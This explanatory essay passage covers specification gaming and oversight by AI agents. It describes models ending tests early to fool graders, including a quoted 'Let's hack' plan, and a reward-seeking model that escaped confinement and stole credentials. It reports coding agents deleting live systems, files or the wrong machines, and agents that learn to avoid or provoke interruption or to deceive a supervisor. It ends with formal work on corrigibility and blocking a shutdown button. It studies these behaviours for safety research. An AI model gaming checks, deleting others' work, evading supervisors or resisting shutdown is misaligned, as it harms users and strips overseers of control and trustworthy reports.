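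The October version doesn't mention either blackout. It reports the same frame counts for the three models that played from screenshots, but also reports that no model improved on Opus 5's run by more than 1%, which is at most 1,600 frames, or about 27 seconds. Avoiding the blackout should have saved the lost battle and the walk back from the Center, which probably took longer than that. The researchers may have repeated the experiment or corrected the result. Until they explain the difference, Kimi K3's large gain is doubtful.

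If the October result is right, it matches what the models did in other games. On a level of SuperTux, a free game similar to Super Mario, Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven models a slow route of 9,498 frames to improve. All seven ended up with routes within 12% of that length. When the models had to find their own route, five finished in 1,918 to 2,432 frames. Four models that started from the slow route but could test up to 200 versions per turn cut it to between 1,847 and 2,228 frames. A model that starts from a route with a needless blackout may therefore keep the blackout because it can't test enough alternatives.

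The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, also had a speedrunning track, but it scored agents on the milestones they reached as well as their time. Milestones make it possible to compare agents that never finish. For example, when Kimi K3 played Pokémon Blue from screenshots, it got no further than receiving the Pokédex, an early milestone, so it has no time to the first badge but would get some credit for milestones.

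Scoring by milestones also limits how much a bad blackout can hurt an agent's score. An agent that reaches six milestones and then spends the rest of its time blacking out in a cave keeps credit for all six, whereas it would have no result if it were scored only on time to the badge. An agent that is badly stuck therefore has little to lose by trying a blackout. If it has already used a Center near its next milestone, the blackout may even improve its score by getting it closer to that milestone faster than walking would.

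## Coding agents that end a test early or rebuild a live system

Claude's blackout in Mt. Moon earned it no score, but language models that write software are often scored in training. They attempt programming tasks, an automatic grader checks the results, and training makes the behavior that earned high grades more likely. If the grader counts a program that has merely stopped as a success, a model can pass by making its program stop early.

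Companies then use these models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands on real computers. An agent that encounters a fault may delete something and rebuild it instead of repairing it. This resembles a speedrunner's reset, except that other people may be using what the agent deletes.

### How stopping can count as passing

Graders usually check code with unit tests, short programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. A grader may infer whether the tests passed from the exit status, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends. By convention, 0 means the program ended normally and any other number means something went wrong. The tests also report which of them failed.

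Suppose a task has 20 tests:

| What happens | Exit status | Failures reported | Passes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is right and every test runs | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The code is wrong on three inputs | not 0 | 3 | 17 |
| The code crashes before the first test | not 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The code stops normally before the first test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grader that checks only the exit status and the failures can't distinguish the first case from the last. No test failed in the last case, but only because no test ran. This can happen when the tests and the code run as a single program, so the tests stop when the code does.

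*Specification Gaming Examples* includes computer players that crashed a game to avoid recording a loss. A coding agent that ends a test early gains more, because the unfinished test is recorded as a pass. The fault is in the measurement, as with the speedrunning timer that stops at death. The agent also loses nothing when the program stops, because it is separate from the program, just as a speedrunner is separate from the character on the screen.

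A model's code often runs in the same place as the code that grades it, and exiting early is one way to exploit this. *Steering RL Training* notes that if researchers define their test cases before the model's code runs, that code can overwrite things the tests depend on. The study counts a solution as cheating when it passes an evaluation the model wrote but not the full set of real tests. A similar comparison would expose an early exit, since a program that does nothing should fail any test that runs and checks its output.

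### A model that planned to stop early

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces reasoning that an OpenAI model wrote during training, which Baker and colleagues first published in March 2025. The model's program kept running out of time. The model wrote that the tests "only call main and check return", meaning that they run the program and check the value it returns. So, in a plan that ended with "Let's hack", it proposed to "return success immediately" whenever the input was empty, without doing the work.

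In this case the tests ran, but the program they called stopped early. The model's stated reason leaves little doubt that it meant to deceive the grader. It turned to the early exit only after its attempts to do the work had timed out. A simple calculation shows why difficult tasks make cheating more attractive.

Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. The model can solve the task honestly with probability p, and the grader catches an early exit with probability d. An honest attempt is then worth p and an early exit 1 − d, so stopping early scores better whenever

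p < 1 − d.

If the model can solve a task 80% of the time and the grader catches half of all early exits, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than an early exit. If the model can solve the task only 5% of the time, an early exit has ten times the expected reward of an honest attempt under the same grader. Even if the grader catches 90% of early exits, exiting early still has twice the expected reward. This fits Rogero's summary of a result from Thaman's 2026 benchmark, that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to when the tasks get harder.

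Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, tried several such instructions on a task where a model cheated 80% of the time. In the results that Rogero reprints, the rate stayed at 80% with "Please do not cheat" and fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Cheating was common under every wording, but the differences between them may be noise, because all the rates are multiples of five, which suggests a small number of attempts.

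### Cheating in the system cards of 2026

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. Their figures generally cover many kinds of cheating and don't show how often a model stops a program early.

Impossible tasks give some of the most useful figures because p is zero, so any pass must come from cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when a prompt discouraged it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% without that prompt and 37.5% with it. The prompt cut Mythos Preview's rate by almost half and Opus 4.6's by a sixth. This is more encouraging than METR's result from the year before.

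OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks and fabricated research results during internal use, though at low rates. Rogero adds that in METR's tests of software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR therefore didn't trust the results as a measure of Sol's abilities. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Some benchmarks show an increase for most companies' models, but another shows a decrease.

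### What learning to cheat does to other behaviour

A model that stops a program early produces bad code, which is a limited harm. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether learning such tricks also changes how a model behaves elsewhere. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming by a model that learns from rewards, and RL is reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research.

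Further training on which answers people preferred removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. That could give developers false confidence, because chats are the easiest place to check.

Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, worked better. The model still learns to cheat, but it does so while following instructions, and the developers find out which graders have loopholes. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that later research has found gaps in it. The Anthropic researchers recommend it as one defence among several.

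Anthropic followed this with a larger experiment. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its confined environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it went ahead after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

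Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack in the cybersecurity tests. This is strong evidence that the training caused the attacks, because the two versions are otherwise the same. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because Qi and colleagues chose environments with known loopholes to imitate a company that had made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader or where misbehaving would not have raised its score. The researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. Unlike the 2025 study, they also found no sabotage of research. They conclude that it pursues reward within the episode by almost any means available. A model like that would stop a program early if doing so passed the test, but would have no reason to if nobody was grading the result.

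This also makes the problem hard to detect. After real security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, much like the impossible coding problems.

EleutherAI had trouble reproducing this kind of learning in openly available models. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, under many forms of reinforcement learning, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for loopholes.

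The scale of training may explain some of the difference, because a model has to find a trick before a reward can reinforce it. If a model tries an early exit by chance once in every 100,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding the trick within 10,000 attempts and is almost certain to find it within a million. A model told to search for loopholes finds it much sooner. A small experiment in which no cheating appears is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in a long training run with the same grader.

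### The Kiro interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses internally and sells to customers. In mid-December 2025, it contributed to an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Financial Times first reported the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives a detailed summary.

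By that account, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The purpose of the changes is unclear, but a senior AWS employee said that in this incident and another, engineers had let the AI agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that Kiro was fixing a fault.

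AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters that it occurred in one of the company's two regions in mainland China, out of 39 regions worldwide. Amazon says that storage, databases and computing were unaffected and that no customer contacted it about the problem. The accounts describe a loss of service and don't mention lost data.

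This was a small incident by AWS standards. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* contrasts it with a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Alexa, Snapchat and Venmo. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer had wider permissions than expected, and the company said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but it is unclear from Amazon's statement whether it did so this time.

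The reply explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion over repair, and it doesn't deny that Kiro made that choice. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and it might not have interrupted the service at all if it had followed a different plan with the permissions it had. The permissions and the plan both seem to have been necessary causes, so "user error" is accurate but incomplete.

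After the incident, AWS made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems. A company might well add such a check after a user's mistake, although The Decoder thinks the change seems to conflict with blaming the user. Amazon also says it reviews every such incident, whatever the size of its effects.

The two sides also disagree about the second incident, which reportedly involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told the news site GeekWire (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*) that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second event does appear to have happened, but the available details don't show whether it involved a reset.

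The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon has a commercial interest in defending a product it sells. The internal review that AWS wrote after the interruption is probably the most informative document. It might show what Kiro was trying to fix, whether it considered a repair, and whether it had information showing that customers were using the system.

If the reported account is right, Kiro deleted the environment deliberately, presumably to get a working one. It would have had just as much reason to do so if the service had been guaranteed to stay up, so the interruption was an unintended side effect under the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues use.

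### Deleting a file to repair it

Coding agents can make the same choice about a single file. They often edit a file by applying a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The patch fails if the file doesn't match what the agent expected. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* investigated complaints about the company's coding agent, Codex, and found that the model sometimes responded to a failed patch by deleting the whole file and creating it again.

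OpenAI calls this "correct in the limit", because the file ends up as it should if every step works. But if something interrupts the agent after the deletion, or the second patch fails as well, the file is gone. If the second step fails once in 100 times, an agent that does this 50 times has about a 40% chance of losing at least one file. Creating the new file before deleting the old one would avoid most of this risk. OpenAI planned to train the behaviour out of later models and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime.

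Other well-known deletions by coding agents weren't resets. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting for the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. Losing those files didn't help the model with its task.

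The GPT-5.6 system card describes a different kind of error, in which deletion was the task itself but Sol had the wrong targets. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on those. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost.

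### Who pays for the reset

An agent that ends a test early fails the designer even in a test environment that nobody else uses, because the designer wanted a working program and didn't get one. But deleting and rebuilding a system there may be what a sensible engineer would do, since the rebuilt system works and nobody depends on the old one.

The break-even rule for deliberate deaths applies here too. Suppose an agent can repair a fault in 120 minutes while the service keeps running, or delete the system and rebuild it with 20 minutes of work. In a test environment, rebuilding saves 100 minutes. In a live system, suppose that it also leaves customers without the service for 13 hours, or 780 minutes. If each minute of interruption counts as much as w minutes of the agent's work, the total costs are

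- repair: 120
- rebuild: 20 + 780w

Repair is better when w is above about 0.13, so even a modest weight on the customers' time rules out the reset. But if the agent gives the interruption no weight, rebuilding is better however long the customers have to wait.

Carry-over also works differently in a live system. A speedrunner dies on purpose because useful progress, such as a boss's defeat, survives. When an agent rebuilds a live system, the problem is what gets lost, which usually belongs to someone else. A script can rebuild a server from its settings, but it can't recover work that a colleague hadn't saved anywhere else. The agent may not know this work exists, in which case it can't include it in the comparison.

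### Whether disposable training environments are to blame

Coding agents typically train in temporary copies of a computer that researchers throw away after each attempt. An agent that deletes everything there and starts again loses only time. Agents may learn from such training that deletion does no harm, which could explain choices like Kiro's. This explanation fits the reports about Kiro, but they don't discuss how the underlying model learned, so they provide no further evidence for it.

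Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same repair tasks. The first copy would get full marks for any working system, including one it had deleted and rebuilt. The second would train alongside a simulated colleague whose files no script could re-create, and would lose marks for destroying them. The researchers would then ask both copies and the original model to repair a new fault in a simulated live system.

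The comparison needs to include the original model, because the two trained copies alone would not show whether disposable environments increased the habit of rebuilding or the model already had it. Suppose the first copy rebuilds the system in 30% of tests and the second in 5%. If the original model rebuilds it in 10%, disposable environments would have increased the habit. If the original model also rebuilds it in 30%, the habit was there before this training began. The model might have picked it up from text by human engineers, who often replace a faulty server instead of repairing it.

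OpenAI has trained a model much like the second copy. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. The results can show that training reduces the habit, but not that earlier training in disposable environments produced it.

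An agent that learns to protect a user's edits may also not learn to avoid other kinds of damage. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' work too, and Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at finishing difficult tasks without doing so. Yet in simulations of use within OpenAI, Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly explains this. It also says that misbehaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish and from assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. An agent with those habits might delete a live system even if it knew that doing so was damaging.

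The agent may also be mistaken about its situation, as Claude may have been in Mt. Moon. It may think that it is working on a test copy or that a backup exists. Researchers could truthfully tell it that customers are using the system and that there is no backup. If the agent then repaired the system instead of rebuilding it, ignorance would be the more likely explanation for the rebuild. But the message might also just prompt the agent to be careful, much as mentioning C-4 may have changed more than one thing for GPT-4.

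All these experiments need a simulation that the agent believes is real, because an agent that recognises a simulation can reasonably conclude that deleting things in it does no harm. For its own tests, OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the results of an agent's commands without changing anything real. It then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol wrongly chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

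## Interruption as something an agent learns to avoid or provoke

A coding agent that ends a test early or rebuilds a server chooses the reset itself. People also interrupt agents, and an agent that is still learning may learn from those interruptions. An interruption overrides the agent's actions for a time and then lets it continue, which can hasten or delay later rewards.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its designers consider more important. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in before it earns anything. If the two jobs take equally long, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

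The robot has correctly learned that outdoor work earns less as long as people keep rescuing it. But the designers meant the rewards to reflect only the job, not the rescues. The lesson also stops being true if the rescues stop, for example because someone has built a roof over the yard.

### Making the interruption part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong propose making an interruption look to the learning algorithm like the agent's own decision. Nobody moves the robot or alters what it observes. Instead, its software temporarily replaces its policy with another one. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

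- The initiation function, I, gives the probability that the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when someone has pressed a button and 0 otherwise.
- The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might stop the robot or drive it indoors.
- The number θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect when I calls for one.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, it takes action a with probability

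θ × I × π_INT(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a).

When θ is below 1, the stop button sometimes does nothing. Orseau and Armstrong allow this because an agent that people always stop in the same place never learns what its actions would do there. They require θ to rise towards 1 as the agent learns, and they prove that the schedule θ = 1 − 1/log t is sufficient, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, the agent still ignores the button about 7% of the time. Each step is independent, so if the button is held down for two steps, the agent ignores it on both only about 0.5% of the time.

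A learning agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, there is an interruption schedule under which its ordinary policy can become as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. However often people have interrupted the agent, it should eventually choose actions as if it will never be interrupted again.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

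Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating the return from taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, each algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q-value in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

A shortened version of the rain example, with γ = 0.9, shows the difference. Indoors, the robot can sort a box for a reward of 0.6, which ends the episode, or go outside for a reward of 0. Outside, it can carry in a box for a reward of 1 or drive back empty for 0, and either action ends the episode. When it rains, the interruption policy makes the robot drive back empty.

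1. The robot goes outside, it rains, and the override makes it drive back. It earns 0.
2. Both algorithms record that driving back empty is worth 0, which is true. Neither changes its estimate for carrying a box, because the robot didn't carry one.
3. Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there. That gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.6, so the robot goes outside.
4. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, which half the time was driving back. Its estimate settles at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays in and sorts boxes.

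Sarsa fails the definition because it accurately predicts what will happen if the interruptions continue. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with Safe-Sarsa, in which a′ is an action drawn from the robot's ordinary policy, whether or not the robot carried it out. Once that policy has learned to carry boxes, the estimate for going outside returns to 0.9.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. They also assume that the updates shrink at a suitable rate and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its ordinary policy explores less and less. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so interruptions could bias a real robot for a long time before the bias disappears.

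Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. For this agent, the shortfall vanishes on average. The result doesn't cover AIXI, because AIXI doesn't explore enough.

They leave open both policy search, in which an algorithm adjusts the policy directly, and interruptions that the agent can expect, such as a stop at 2 a.m. every night. A robot should put down whatever it is carrying before 2 a.m., but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to.

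### Provoking an interruption

An interruption can also help an agent. Suppose a robot has finished its work and its dock is 20 steps away. It earns 50 points for reaching the dock and loses 1 point per step. If it enters a walkway reserved for people, 3 steps away, someone picks it up and puts it on the dock, and it loses no points while being carried. Walking to the dock earns 50 − 20 = 30 points, while entering the walkway earns 50 − 3 = 47.

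If the robot learns from interruptions as it does from any other event, it benefits from provoking one whenever doing so takes fewer than 20 steps. The death warp has the same break-even rule, with a checkpoint in place of the person. If being carried took 5 of the robot's steps, the limit would fall to 15. If the next job were where the robot already stood, the same interruption would add a 20-step walk back, so the robot would learn to keep out of the walkway.

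Q-learning alone doesn't remove the incentive. When the robot enters the walkway and then ends up at the dock, the algorithm learns this transfer as part of how the building works, just as it would learn where a lift goes. The high value of the dock then raises the value of entering the walkway.

Orseau and Armstrong's scheme would have the robot drive itself to the dock under the interruption policy. If the dock is also 20 steps from the walkway, Q-learning values the trip through the walkway at 50 − 3 − 20 = 27. That is less than the 30 for going directly, so the robot no longer has an incentive to seek interruption. An interruption offers no shortcut because the override uses only actions that the robot could have chosen itself.

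This works only if the override changes the robot's actions and nothing else. If the designer also suspends the step penalty during interruptions, driving home from the walkway incurs no penalty, and provoking an interruption is again worth 47. The same happens if the software stops recording during the override and treats the first state after it as directly following the last state before it, because the drive is then recorded as a jump.

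*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different remedy, in which the interrupted agent continues its task in a simulation and receives simulated reward as if it had not been interrupted. While someone carried the real robot to the dock, the simulated robot would still be 20 steps away, so it would not learn that entering the walkway is a shortcut. The designer would have to leave the eventual return to the real world out of the training record, because otherwise the jump to the dock would reappear at that point.

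Another apparent remedy is to delete every episode that contains an interruption. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a LessWrong post, shows that this can make an agent choose an action that leads to more interruptions. In its example, action b is worth γ/2. Action a is worth only γ/3 on average, because it sometimes leads to an outcome worth 2/3 and sometimes to a worse state, where someone always interrupts. Deleting the interrupted episodes leaves only the good outcome in the data, so the estimated value of action a doubles to 2γ/3 and the agent switches to it. The interruptions remove bad results from the data, much as crashing a game kept the computer players that were about to lose from having a loss recorded.

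### The gridworld test of 2017

Leike and colleagues turned the avoidance problem into a small test. An agent has to walk down a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. One square of the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button disables this mechanism, but the agent has to take a detour to reach it.

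Pressing the button raises the agent's average reward. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. An agent that takes the direct route gets 40 in the half of episodes where it isn't interrupted and −100 in the half where it is, for an average of −30. An agent that presses the button always gets 36. The hidden performance function counts only episodes without an interruption, so by that measure the detour only adds steps.

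Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C, which learns from the actions its current policy takes, learned to press the button. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, an extension of DQN based on Q-learning, did not learn to press it.

Rainbow's result depended on which move the code used for learning. When the mechanism held the agent, the software replaced its chosen move, left, with a move up into a wall. The researchers had to make Rainbow learn from the move up. Otherwise, it would have learned that going left sometimes leads nowhere, and treated the interruption as a feature of the corridor.

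The test covers only half of the definition, because interruptions in it never benefit the agent. A companion test could include a square where the override sometimes takes the agent straight to the goal, and check whether the agent goes out of its way to reach that square.

### Which algorithms respond to being overridden

The difference depends on the quantity that the algorithm ends up maximising. Leike and colleagues attributed it to whether an algorithm is on-policy, and learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, and can learn about a different one. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation isn't quite right, because Safe-Sarsa, which they call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy and still learns as if nobody overrode it.

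An agent can respond to overrides by steering towards states where they are less of a problem, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its policy so that the override doesn't trigger, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects it.

To separate these, Langlois and Everitt built a task that an agent can do in a simulation or in reality. Doing it properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3. To ensure exploration, the task 10% of the time puts the agent in the setting it didn't choose. The average rewards below follow from these numbers.

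| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | −2.6 |
| Standard Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, has to abort | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Behaves | Exploits | 2.7 |
| (An honest agent) | Reality | Behaves | Behaves | 1.8 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. Standard Sarsa learned to avoid the place where the supervisor would stop it, but not to change the behaviour that got it stopped. The evolution strategy learned to deceive the supervisor. Like the method Chrabaszcz and colleagues used on Q\*bert, it judges whole policies by the reward they earn. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning's low score arguably makes it preferable, because its failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

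Ignoring overrides has a drawback, though. In another of the 2017 gridworlds, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes most of the agent's later moves random. When Langlois and Everitt trained the same algorithms on a smaller version, those that left an off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Q-learning treated the random moves as something that would not happen again.

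Q-learning can handle both the whisky and the off switch correctly if the designer has the software record the whisky's effect as part of the environment and the off switch as a change of action. The dock example depends on the same choice, which the designer has to make because the algorithm doesn't determine it.

### Learning from takeovers on purpose

Researchers who train robots with human help often want the robot to learn from interruptions, because a person who takes the controls shows it something useful. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward bonus for every step that a person controls, so that the robot explores the kinds of actions people used to correct it.

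Adding a bonus at the point of takeover rewards the robot for needing help. The critic, a network that estimates the value of actions, normally bases each estimate partly on the one for the next state, so the bonus also raises the value of the steps before the takeover. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the step just before a takeover gains about 0.495 and the one before that about 0.49, even though the robot was failing on those steps.

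Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore train two critics. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus but takes its estimate for the next state from the first, so the bonus stays on the steps the person controlled. Safe-Sarsa similarly changes the estimate for the next state to stop the effect of an interruption from spreading backwards.

In simulated tasks, the success rate stayed stable with two critics for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but fell with one critic as the bonus grew. This comparison measured success rather than takeovers, so it is only indirect evidence that the single-critic robots were provoking people to step in. A robot could easily provoke a takeover by stalling, since people in a study with eight participants tended to take over when the robot had made no progress for a while.

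An agent with no reason to seek or avoid interruptions can still handle them badly. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, 2026) simulated drones whose policy keeps a running memory of what it has observed. During an override, that memory fills with the results of someone else's flying, and the drones had more collisions after they regained control. Three designs gave the network information about the interruption, and the best of them cut these collisions by 74%. The 2016 theorems don't address this problem because they concern what an agent learns over time and assume that it always knows its current state.

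### Whether this applies to language models

One objection is that these theorems are about tables of values for small, fully visible worlds and have little bearing on language models. Developers usually train these models with policy gradient methods, which make high-scoring outputs more likely and don't need a table of Q-values.

The objection is right about the reassuring part of the theory, since the Q-learning proof does not show that a language model will ignore interruptions. But Leike and colleagues list policy gradient methods among those that are not safely interruptible without changes, and a method that simply favours high-scoring behaviour is more like the evolution strategy than Q-learning. If anything, the theory suggests that language models will adapt to interruptions that affect their reward.

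Length limits provide some evidence. During training, software cuts off any answer that exceeds a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). This ends the attempt, so it is a termination rather than an interruption, but the designer faces the same decision about what to record. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares the options for a model solving maths problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

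When the researchers scored cut-off answers as zero, the model learned to avoid being cut off. In one run, about 40% of answers were cut off at first. That share fell sharply over the first 100 training steps, which accounted for most of the early rise in the score, since finished answers were becoming less accurate. When the researchers instead dropped cut-off answers from training, their share rose steadily and overall accuracy declined. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking.

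The scoring rule may explain this. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If half of the finished answers are right, a right answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1, and one dropped for running out of space as 0. An attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right therefore scores better on average if it runs out of space. The LessWrong post describes the same deletion problem, which here occurs in a language model.

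The effect of this incentive varies with the set-up. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) also found, with coding models, that dropping more of the cut-off answers made outputs grow faster towards the limit. But in *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning models, dropping cut-off answers led to longer answers with a limit of 20,000 tokens and shorter ones with a limit of 8,000.

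A clearer case is Composer, a coding model that its developer, Cursor, trains on interactions with real users. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

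Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This is closer to provoking an interruption than to avoiding one, since a question hands control back to the user. While monitoring the model, Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and less, so they changed the reward.

Training can also remove some of these incentives from language models. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that scores each action by its immediate result and an overseer's approval, leaving out later rewards. The paper proves that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the state its current action leads to. A MONA-trained robot three steps from the walkway would gain nothing from being carried to the dock later, unless the overseer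 approved of its heading there.

Part of the objection still holds. The 2016 approach changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, as noted on Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment. A language model can read that a person will pause it at a certain point and plan around the pause without ever having experienced one, which no rule for updating a table addresses.

Current guidance on AI agents mostly uses the word "interruptibility" in a different sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. A tamper-proof mechanism would prevent an agent from pressing the button in the 2017 gridworld, but it would not stop the robot from entering the walkway, because the robot triggers the mechanism without tampering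 with it.

Tests of language models have also concentrated on other questions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupts web-browsing agents with new instructions, measures how well they adapt, and finds that most of the improvement comes within about 10 actions. To test for provocation, researchers could train two copies of a model on tasks with a limited number of steps and have a simulated operator pause each copy whenever it attempted something risky. Each pause would give the first copy extra steps but take steps away from the second. If, after training, the first copy attempted risky actions more often than both the second copy and the original model, it would probably have learned to provoke the pauses.

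## Shutdown as something an agent might want

An agent can learn from experience how pauses affect its reward, but not how a shutdown does, because after a shutdown the agent doesn't act again unless someone restarts it. If it knows about its off switch, it can still include shutdown in its plans and, depending on its goals, may try to stop people from using the switch or try to make them use it.

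*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned this into a small formal problem. It defines an AI system as corrigible if the system cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for example by changing its goals or turning it off. The agent in the paper has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The goal was to find a function that would make the agent shut down on request without giving it a reason to prevent or provoke the request.

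### One button, two utility functions

In their model, the agent acts once, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's normal utility function applies. If someone does, a second function applies, which gives a high score for shutting down and a low score for anything else. The agent will therefore obey the button, but it may first try to influence whether anyone presses it.

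Suppose its normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. At a cost of 1 in lost work, the agent can block access to the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or misbehave, which raises it to 90%. The lost work counts only if nobody presses the button. If shutting down is worth c, the agent expects

- 5 + 0.5c for leaving the button alone
- 8.1 + 0.1c for blocking it
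- 0.9 + 0.9c for provoking someone to press it.

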